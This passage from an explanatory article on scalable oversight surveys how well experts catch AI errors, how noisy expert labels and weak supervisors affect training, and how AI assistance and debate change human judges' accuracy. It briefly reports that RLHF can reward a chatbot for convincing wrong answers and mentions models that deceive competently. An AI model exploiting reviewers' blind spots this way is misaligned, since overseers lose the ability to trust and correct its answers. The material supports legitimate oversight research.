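A reviewer with these habits who checked 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time would find 22 of its 50 errors and reject 76 right answers. About 22% of the reviewer's objections would be justified, compared with 12% for the blind GPQA expert, but about 3% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 1%. Reviewers who lean towards the model therefore make fewer mistaken objections, but their approval is less reliable.

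These figures are uncertain because neither clinician matched the key on 97 of the questions. If the key is wrong on some of them, a clinician who sided with GPT-4 against it may have been right, and the true catch rate is higher than 44%. Leaving out all 97 would raise the clinicians' agreement with the key to somewhere between 73% and 85%. That range is too high because every remaining question has at least one clinician who matched the key. The validators' score on Diamond is too high for the same reason.

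The results also can't show how the same clinicians would have done without seeing GPT-4's answers. They might have scored higher, because most of those answers were wrong. Or they might have made the same mistakes on their own, since questions that mislead a model can also mislead a doctor.

### Specialists who review AI-written work

Research reports are a harder test, because a single report can contain hundreds of claims and checking one of them can take hours. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the claims they then judged were hidden tests with known answers,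 and the specialists knew their full pay depended on passing such tests.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five of these claims were false, so rejecting them all would have scored 80%, though the specialists had no way of knowing that proportion. If they accepted every true claim, they caught 51% of the false ones. If they wrongly rejected 10% of the true claims, they caught about 54%. If they wrongly rejected every true claim, they caught 76%, but that is hardly believable.

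Huang and colleagues call this result "The 60% Ceiling", but experts did better on a different task. When they later ruled on specific objections that AI agents had raised to the recorded verdicts, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over four rounds.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct assessments, almost the same rates as the clinicians. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than of the false negatives (40%).

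Omissions seem to be hard to catch in other work too. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The checker can often compare the note with a recording or their own memory of the visit. But the paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

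| Who checked what | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA expert who answers blind (calculated) | 88% | 35% | 53 points |
| Experts, short programs | 98% | 1% | 97 points |
| Clinicians, medical exam answers | 44% | 8% | 36 points |
| Experts, assessments of teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 34 points |
| Specialists, claims in research reports | 51–76% | unknown | unknown |

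In the table, the reviewers of medical answers and teaching videos rarely objected, and they missed about half or more of the errors. The programmers also rarely objected to correct work, but they missed almost no errors. The questions and the people differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that seeing an answer made anybody worse.

Specialists often leave steps out of mathematical proofs, and filling them in can take real work, even though a written proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a paper at the frontier may not be much easier than writing it. Readers of human papers save effort by relying on what they know about an author's reliability. This would not help with an AI system that produced 100 papers a day, because they would all come from the same source.

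Figures for the share of errors that reviewers catch in AI-written proofs are hard to find, because the reviewers' verdict is usually treated as the truth. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), two or three mathematicians refereed each of 16 research-level proofs by three AI systems. They found 24 errors and judged 13 of the proofs to be flawed, but nobody knows how many errors they missed. Of the proofs they graded, the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked fewer than 3% as uncertain. However, they had a reference solution for some of the problems, which makes grading much easier, and they may have been wrong even when they were confident.

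Later checks give some idea of what careful reviewers overlook. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten AI-written advances in mathematics and computer science. It found no confirmed substantive error in the main results, but reported that human verification was incomplete. Two months later, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reported that an automated checker had found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that experts might have needed substantial effort to find them. Both findings can be true, because a paper can contain a mistake that doesn't invalidate its main theorem.

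A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, even the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis described in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). But somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), specialists translated 50 published theorems into formal statements by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then looked for mistakes, and the specialists confirmed that they had mistranslated 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needed to be true. Most of these assumptions were trivial, the kind a human reader fills in without noticing.

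## Training a model on expert judgements that are often wrong

Developers train a model on thousands of human judgements, so a mistake in one judgement doesn't necessarily become a mistake in the model. If experts are right 65% of the time, a model trained on their answers can be far more accurate than they are, but it can also be less accurate. This depends mainly on whether the experts' mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

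### Errors that average out

Suppose a company has many four-option chemistry questions and no answer key. It pays one expert to answer each question and trains a model to predict the expert's answer (the *label*). The questions fall into several kinds, such as those asking for the product of a certain type of reaction. Within each kind, 65% of the labels are right and 11.7% fall on each of the three wrong options.

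The model cannot tell from a question whether the expert made a mistake, so its best guess at the label is always the right answer. A model that has learned to give that answer matches only 65% of the labels but gets every question right. This works like a large vote among experts, except that the votes come from different questions of the same kind, so each question needs only one label.

*Symmetric* noise means wrong labels are spread evenly over the wrong options. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), a learner with unlimited data can then recover the truth as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of options. With four options, the limit is 75%. GPQA's non-experts were wrong 66% of the time, so such a learner could recover the truth even from their labels if their errors were spread evenly, which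 is doubtful.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, allow the errors to depend on the question. They define a *relative signal strength* for each question. When exactly one answer is right, this is the share of labels on the right answer minus the share on the most common wrong one, or zero if a wrong answer is the most common. For the chemistry experts it is 0.65 − 0.117 ≈ 0.53. If the signal strength is above κ on all but a share ε of the questions, a model trained on *n* labels has an expected error of at most roughly

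ε + (1/κ) × √(*V*/*n*)

above the best possible, where *V* measures how flexible the model is. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Buying more labels shrinks the second term but not the first, ε. By this bound, the company needs about 3.5 times as many expert labels as perfect ones (1/0.53²). With non-experts who are right 34% of the time and choose each wrong option 22% of the time, κ is 0.12 and the company needs about 70 times as many.

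The theorem assumes that the labels are independent draws and that the model will later face the same mix of questions. The model must also be able to represent the rule that gives the most frequent label for every question, and training must find the rule that fits the labels best. Large neural networks often memorise individual wrong labels instead. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues train only a simple classifier on top of a network that has already learned useful features without the noisy labels.

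### Errors that experts share

Now suppose that all experts share a misconception on 26% of the questions. This figure is the upper estimate of the share of flawed questions in GPQA, used here only for illustration. If the experts answer 88% of the rest correctly, their overall accuracy is still 65%. But a model that fits their labels will reproduce the misconceptions and reach only 74% accuracy.

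The table compares three groups of experts who are all right 65% of the time. It assumes unlimited labels.

| Pattern of the experts' answers | Trained model is right | Trained model matches a new expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 65% right on every question, with errors spread evenly | 100% | 65% |
| All give the same wrong answer on 26% of questions, 88% right on the rest | 74% | 91% |
| 90% right on half the questions; on the other half, 40% right and 60% on one wrong option | 50% | 75% |

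In the last row, training lowers accuracy, just as a large vote among such experts would. The right-hand column also shows a problem for testing. A model that was always right would match a new expert only 65% of the time in every row, so a company that could grade only against expert answers would prefer the model that is right 74% of the time to a perfect one.

A better training method can't be guaranteed to fix this. If the company knew which 26% of questions had worthless labels, it could have the model guess at random on those, raising its accuracy to 80.5%. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can do better than that in the worst case.

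They also tested labels from real people, on small photographs of ten types of object. About 40% of the labels were wrong, but a simple classifier trained on them was right on 95.7% of new images, compared with 98.7% when trained on a cleaner set of human labels. They estimate that the most frequent label is wrong on at most 4% of the images. This is good evidence that a high error rate can be harmless, but the 40% is somewhat artificial, because the people who compiled the set collected three labels per image and kept a wrong one whenever there was one. Most people can also recognise everyday objects easily, so shared misconceptions are probably rarer here than in graduate-level chemistry.

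### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Most experiments on this question use a weaker AI model in place of the human. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they took a much larger, already capable model and trained it further on those labels, a step called *fine-tuning*. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate the best performance it could reach. They call the result weak-to-strong generalisation if the large model (the student) beats the small one (the supervisor).

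Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 65% of the time, the ceiling is 95% and the student reaches 80%, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the wrong labels.

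The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, a GPT-4-level student trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. On chess puzzles, the student recovered more than 40% of the gap when the models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

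The weakest results came from reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. A *reward model* predicts which of two chatbot answers a human rater would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The "correct" answers in this task were human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student could avoid repeating the raters' mistakes.

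### Imitation of the supervisor

These gains look surprising given the theorem on noisy labels. A weak model's mistakes depend on the question, so when it gets a question wrong, the most frequent label for that question is usually wrong too. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that only fits the labels should copy its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. The gains depend on training stopping well before the student becomes an exact copy, and on the student having already learned a good deal about the task, so that the labels mostly serve to specify which task to do.

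*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proposes a mechanism by which a strong model can outperform the weak model that labelled its training data. For example, some chemistry questions might contain both an easy clue, such as a familiar functional group, and a hard one, such as a subtle effect of the molecule's shape. The weak model labels these questions correctly from the easy clue. The strong model can learn from those labels how the hard clue relates to the answer, then use the hard clue on questions where the easy one is missing. In the paper's tests, weak-to-strong gains appeared where the data contained many examples with both kinds of clue.

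Imitation still did harm when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes, even before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by mixing each weak label with the student's own current answer during training, which let a confident student keep disagreeing with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

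They then changed the pattern of errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly. The student barely improved on it. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels matched that supervisor's accuracy. The student trained on these was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

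A more extreme test put the supervisor's verdict in the question, so that the student could copy it. This made the supervisor easier to imitate without changing its accuracy. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the mixed labels.

### Later work on weak supervisors

Later theoretical work mostly supports the warning about imitation. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when weak labels are biased, training on them doesn't in general converge on the truth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and recommends using an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor and stopping training early.

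*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the most direct result on how patterns in supervisors' errors affect a student, the model trained on their labels. A student that can represent only some patterns in the labels learns the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In the paper's example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student trained on one set's labels has an error of 3, while a student trained on the other's has an error of 6. The proofs cover only linear models.

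Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to identify the best supervisors for a student. As with experts' votes, agreement between supervisors can hide an error they all make. A developer needs some correct answers, though often not many.

Other researchers try to use fewer of the bad labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognise questions the strong model can already answer. They use the strong model's own answers to those questions and weak labels for the rest. This method beat the usual ones on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the model's internal activity to learn which weak labels to trust. It warns that confidently wrong labels can ruin training when the new questions differ from the old ones.

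The largest improvement came from AI agents. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same problem within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training data, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

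The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which the system calculated from correct answers. A company whose experts are right 65% of the time would not have this score. The result shows that the student's knowledge could be recovered, but not that anyone could have found the right method without the correct answers.

### Training on easy questions

A developer could also train a model only on easy questions, where experts make few mistakes, and hope that it applies the same skill to harder ones. This kind of transfer is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

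The evidence is mixed on whether models trained on easy questions do better on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy. The models also improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work by Hase and colleagues in which training on easy data was almost as good as training on hard data. But when they sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others, the benefit was largest at neighbouring levels. It shrank as the gap widened, and sometimes the model did worse than with no training.

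Two details make this less bleak for human oversight. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty by how often thousands of language models failed a question, and found that this measure is only weakly related to what people find hard. The questions that experts can label reliably may therefore include many that are hard for a model. Kordi and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that when models were trained on easy planning problems, every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on hard ones, and a form of reinforcement learning did best.

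On easy questions, the true answer and the answer an expert would give are the same. Labels on these questions therefore can't determine whether a model learns to give the true answer or the expert's answer, and the difference matters only on hard questions.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that models can pick up the wrong feature. They tested easy-to-hard methods and *unsupervised* ones, which use no labels. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The researchers conclude that earlier tests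 were probably too optimistic, because they used data in which nothing stood out more than truth. They did not test fine-tuning on weak labels.

### Do people err like weak models?

A small language model doesn't make the same mistakes as a chemist, which is an obvious objection to the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to make their results too optimistic. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, perhaps because nothing in their earlier training had prepared them to imitate a small model. But language models learn from human writing, including its misconceptions, so they may imitate human mistakes much more easily. The test that included the supervisor's verdict in the question suggests how much this could reduce the student's accuracy.

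Human errors could also be easier to overcome than a weak model's. Slips and gaps in one expert's knowledge are close to random, so combining judgements from several experts could cancel them out, which isn't possible with a single weak model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that its methods, which give less weight to labels the supervisor seems unsure of, still need adapting to human bias and differences in expertise.

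*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used real human labels, from five people who judged which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60% of the time on the test examples, while a language model could reach 80% when its prompt included correctly labelled examples. With the human labels in the prompt instead, the model scored well below 80%. But there were only 48 such labels, and about 26 of them (53.8%) were right. That is far too few labels for even random errors to average out, so the result doesn't show that the errors were systematic.

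The same researchers developed a method that needs no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On the blog posts, it matched the 80%. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, it predicted the majority opinion of four people better than training on one human label per comparison did.

They also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from Anthropic's usual human labels and the other with one built without human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

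Human labels remain necessary when the model can't guess what people want. The researchers invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and their method did no better than chance on this task. None of these experiments used specialists' answers to questions as hard as GPQA's, so we can still only infer how far a strong model could surpass such labels.

### The pattern matters more than the rate

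In both the theory and the experiments, labels of equal accuracy produced very different student models. The error rate mainly affects how many labels a developer needs, while what the model learns from enough labels depends on how systematic the errors are. Few of the answer keys in GPQA Diamond have been found to be wrong, which is some reason for optimism that experts who answer blind don't have widespread shared misconceptions.

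When experts judge a model's finished answers, a lower error rate can go with worse training data. If a model is right 95% of the time, GPQA experts who answer each question before seeing the model's answer, and then accept or reject it, would give the correct verdict only 66% of the time. The clinicians who could see GPT-4's answers accepted 92% of the right ones and 56% of the wrong ones. At those rates, their verdicts on the same model would be correct 90% of the time.

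Suppose a developer uses each set of verdicts to train a classifier that accepts or rejects answers, and the rates are the same for every type of answer. A classifier trained on the blind experts' verdicts learns to reject every wrong answer, because those experts reject most wrong answers and accept most right ones. The clinicians accept most wrong answers as well as most right ones, so a classifier trained on their verdicts learns to accept everything.

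Wrong judgements harm a reward model less, because it predicts how likely people are to accept an answer. Trained on the clinicians' verdicts, it would score right answers at 92% and wrong ones at 56%, which is enough to choose between them. It fails when people accept a wrong answer more often than the right one. Reinforcement learning rewards a chatbot for finding those wrong answers. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

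## Whether AI assistance helps people catch a model's errors

If training rewards a chatbot for convincing wrong answers, the people who judge its answers need to get better at spotting errors. Developers could give these people an AI system, either a separate one or another copy of the chatbot, that questions an answer, argues against it or finds evidence. Whether this works depends on how people use the help, which can't be predicted from the AI's design alone.

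### Judges as a subject for experiments

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published before language models could argue a case, Irving and Askell (2019) wrote that training an AI system on people's answers would be a purely technical problem if people answered every question reliably. But people have limited knowledge and many biases, and how well they answer depends on how they are asked. Irving and Askell concluded that researchers have to measure these effects with human participants. They announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for the work.

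Irving and Askell's main example was *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and gives up mistaken beliefs when they are exposed could reach answers they would never have found alone. A judge who accepts anything that supports their existing beliefs would reward debaters for exploiting that tendency. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and did not know whether most people are above it.

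Irving and Askell proposed starting with people as the debaters. In one informal trial, two people debated a question from theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge, who believed the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

Their conditions for a useful experiment resemble those for a sandwiching experiment. The researchers must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge also needs some facts to check, so two people who have seen a coin land can't usefully debate the result in front of someone who hasn't.

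### Conversations with a model

Bowman and colleagues published the first optimistic result in 2022. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. The questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts. On both, people with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that this contributed to the higher accuracy.

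*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who built FindTheFlaws, reports a later reanalysis of these conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

The MMLU results fit a simpler strategy than cross-examining the model, in which people answer the questions they know and trust the model on the rest. If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, we would expect longer conversations to end better. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of those 30 and 70% of the others. The person answers 30 correctly without help and gets another 49 right by copying the model. The total of 79% beats the model's 70%,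 although the person never found a flaw in anything the model wrote. The gain disappears when the model also knows those 30 answers, because the person then has nothing to correct.

The number of messages is weak evidence by itself, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. The simple strategy also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where people may notice things in a text that the model misses.

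Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would matter as little as possible. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The researchers chose questions so that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Participants guessed an answer, talked with GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They couldn't search the web, but they received instructions on the strategies that Bowman's participants had found helpful.

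Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answer every time.

Each of the 192 participants had one case in which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended with the right answer, a catch rate of 38%. To reach 71% accuracy overall, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore 20 points more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, compared with 36 points for the clinicians who checked GPT-4's medical answers.

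Not all of those 72 successes came from finding an error. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong earlier. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or has consistent false beliefs.

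Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. They scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, a difference too small to show an overall advantage. But they were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong, and they generally moved less towards its answer. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible because someone who has read only one side has little reason to look for the other. The chance of a £6 bonus for strategies that an AI system could usefully imitate had no measurable effect.

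### Online research after seeing the answer

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, mostly in the same fields as before. For each question, a participant stated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

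Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For instance, one question was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in a single word, and looking up both versions of that word was a high priority on the list.

The group given lists of suggested questions scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better lists might have helped more. But even the people without lists, after 20 minutes of research, scored no higher than the 75% they could have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

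Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may trust the conclusion.

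Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of individual scores was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 to 6 points in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the answers may have helped the weakest researchers and hurt the strongest. If so, a developer would gain less from combining several people's verdicts, because the verdicts would be less independent.

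The harm seems to come mainly from showing the model's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked facts with different kinds of AI help. When they saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the items the model got wrong. When they saw only the evidence or only search results, they were slightly more accurate than without help, though the difference could be due to chance. Showing two outputs with opposite verdicts also seemed to reduce over-reliance, which is consistent with Recchia's first experiment, where reading both arguments helped.

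Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk. If an assistant "spoon-feeds" people an answer with a persuasive explanation, they may always defer to the assistant, in which case having a human in the loop adds nothing.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were less accurate. Someone who supervises a current model on GPQA questions is less accurate than the model.

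### A large test of opportunity and risk

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Many of the tasks resemble real oversight, such as judging whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people judged each item without help, three others judged it with one kind of AI assistance, and another three with a second kind. The study treated each group of three as a committee and used its most common answer.

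Shi and colleagues define *opportunity* as the share of all items on which the committee is right and the model wrong, and *risk* as the share on which the committee is wrong and the model right. Replacing the model's answer with the committee's corrects an error on the first group of items and introduces one on the second. A perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if either side has one, would reach

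accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity.

Their figures for unaided committees and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 give this breakdown of the items:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The model answered 65.3% of items correctly and the committees 62.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would give 78.0% accuracy, a gain of 12.7 percentage points over the model alone. If human and model errors had been unrelated, the gain would have been 21.7 points (0.625 × 0.347), so shared errors reduced it by nine points.

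On seven of the eight datasets, human committees still corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and those of either model.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance, both designed to limit over-reliance. In one, Sonnet proposed three candidate answers with a short rationale for each. People saw the answers in random order and were not shown Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

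| Committee accuracy | No help | Sonnet's three candidates | No help | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the same model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Items the same model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. These rates imply that the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% with Sonnet's candidates and from 13.2% to about 8.0% with Gemini's smaller set of questions. A perfect selector would then reach about 72% with Sonnet instead of 78%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that Gemini's help had been useful and miss that it had made people worse at catching Gemini's mistakes.

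The figures for items the model got wrong aren't quite catch rates, because a committee can reject the model's wrong answer but choose another wrong one. On tasks with two options, the measures are the same.

Giving people more answers to choose from did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another of its three was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the dataset about deceptive messages, and 16% on one about which chatbot reply a user had preferred. Gemini's smaller questions often left people little to answer themselves. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

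One item shows how a reasonable explanation can mislead people. Participants had to say which of two replies a user preferred after asking whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three people without assistance correctly chose the reply with the film question. Sonnet argued that this question was out of place, Gemini called it irrelevant or made up, and all six people with assistance chose the other reply. The models' objection was sensible given the evidence they had, but the film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which nobody in the experiment could see.

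The comparisons between conditions are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But with both kinds of help, accuracy fell by about 15 points when the model was wrong and rose when it was right. We would expect this pattern if people deferred to the model, and it is hard to see how differences between the groups could produce it.

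The advice also differed from the model answers used for comparison. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. On the one made up of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered committee accuracy by 26 points, probably partly because the advice was worse. But both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on a dataset about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, so assistance can be very useful on some tasks.

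The participants were not specialists in the subjects they judged, and the advertised pay was $15 for an hour. Shi and colleagues also chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute. The 12.7% is therefore not a forecast for stronger models, since the opportunity can't be more than 5% if a model is right 95% of the time.

To use this opportunity, a developer has to know when to prefer the human answer. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing in 260 combinations of dataset, model, assistance and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points below always using the better of the two sources. Xu and colleagues had found only a tiny gain from comparing confidence. Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the verdict, or asking for their judgement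 before they see any advice, either of which would keep human judgements more independent.

### Debate

A debate starts with a question and two possible answers. The developer assigns each answer to a different copy of the same strong model. Each copy writes an argument for its answer, then reads and replies to the other's arguments for a fixed number of rounds. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

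The hope is that a debater who lies will lose, because the opponent knows as much and can point out the lie. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw, not find it. In the earlier example about a protein, one debater falsely claims that it binds zinc and the other denies it. The judge learns from this which fact the answer depends on, but still can't tell who is right unless one of the debaters can point to something the judge can check.

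Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The consultant is normally assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it favours, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, an oversight method can easily beat ordinary consultancy and still be less accurate than trusting the model. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy in both experiments. In 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

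Early results depended on what the judge could see. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with language models as debaters, for both human and AI judges. In their experiments, more persuasive debaters led to better judgements, but stronger consultants led to worse ones because judges agreed with them more often.

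Hiding a text from the judge is a poor way to simulate a gap in expertise, because the judge can probably understand the decisive passage once a debater quotes it. GPQA's non-experts could search the whole web and still answered only 34% of the questions correctly. Someone without training in chemistry might not understand a quoted paragraph about a reaction mechanism, even if it would settle the question for a chemist. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks with no hidden text, using weaker AI models as judges, and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

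*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is the newest study with human judges, and it also has no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

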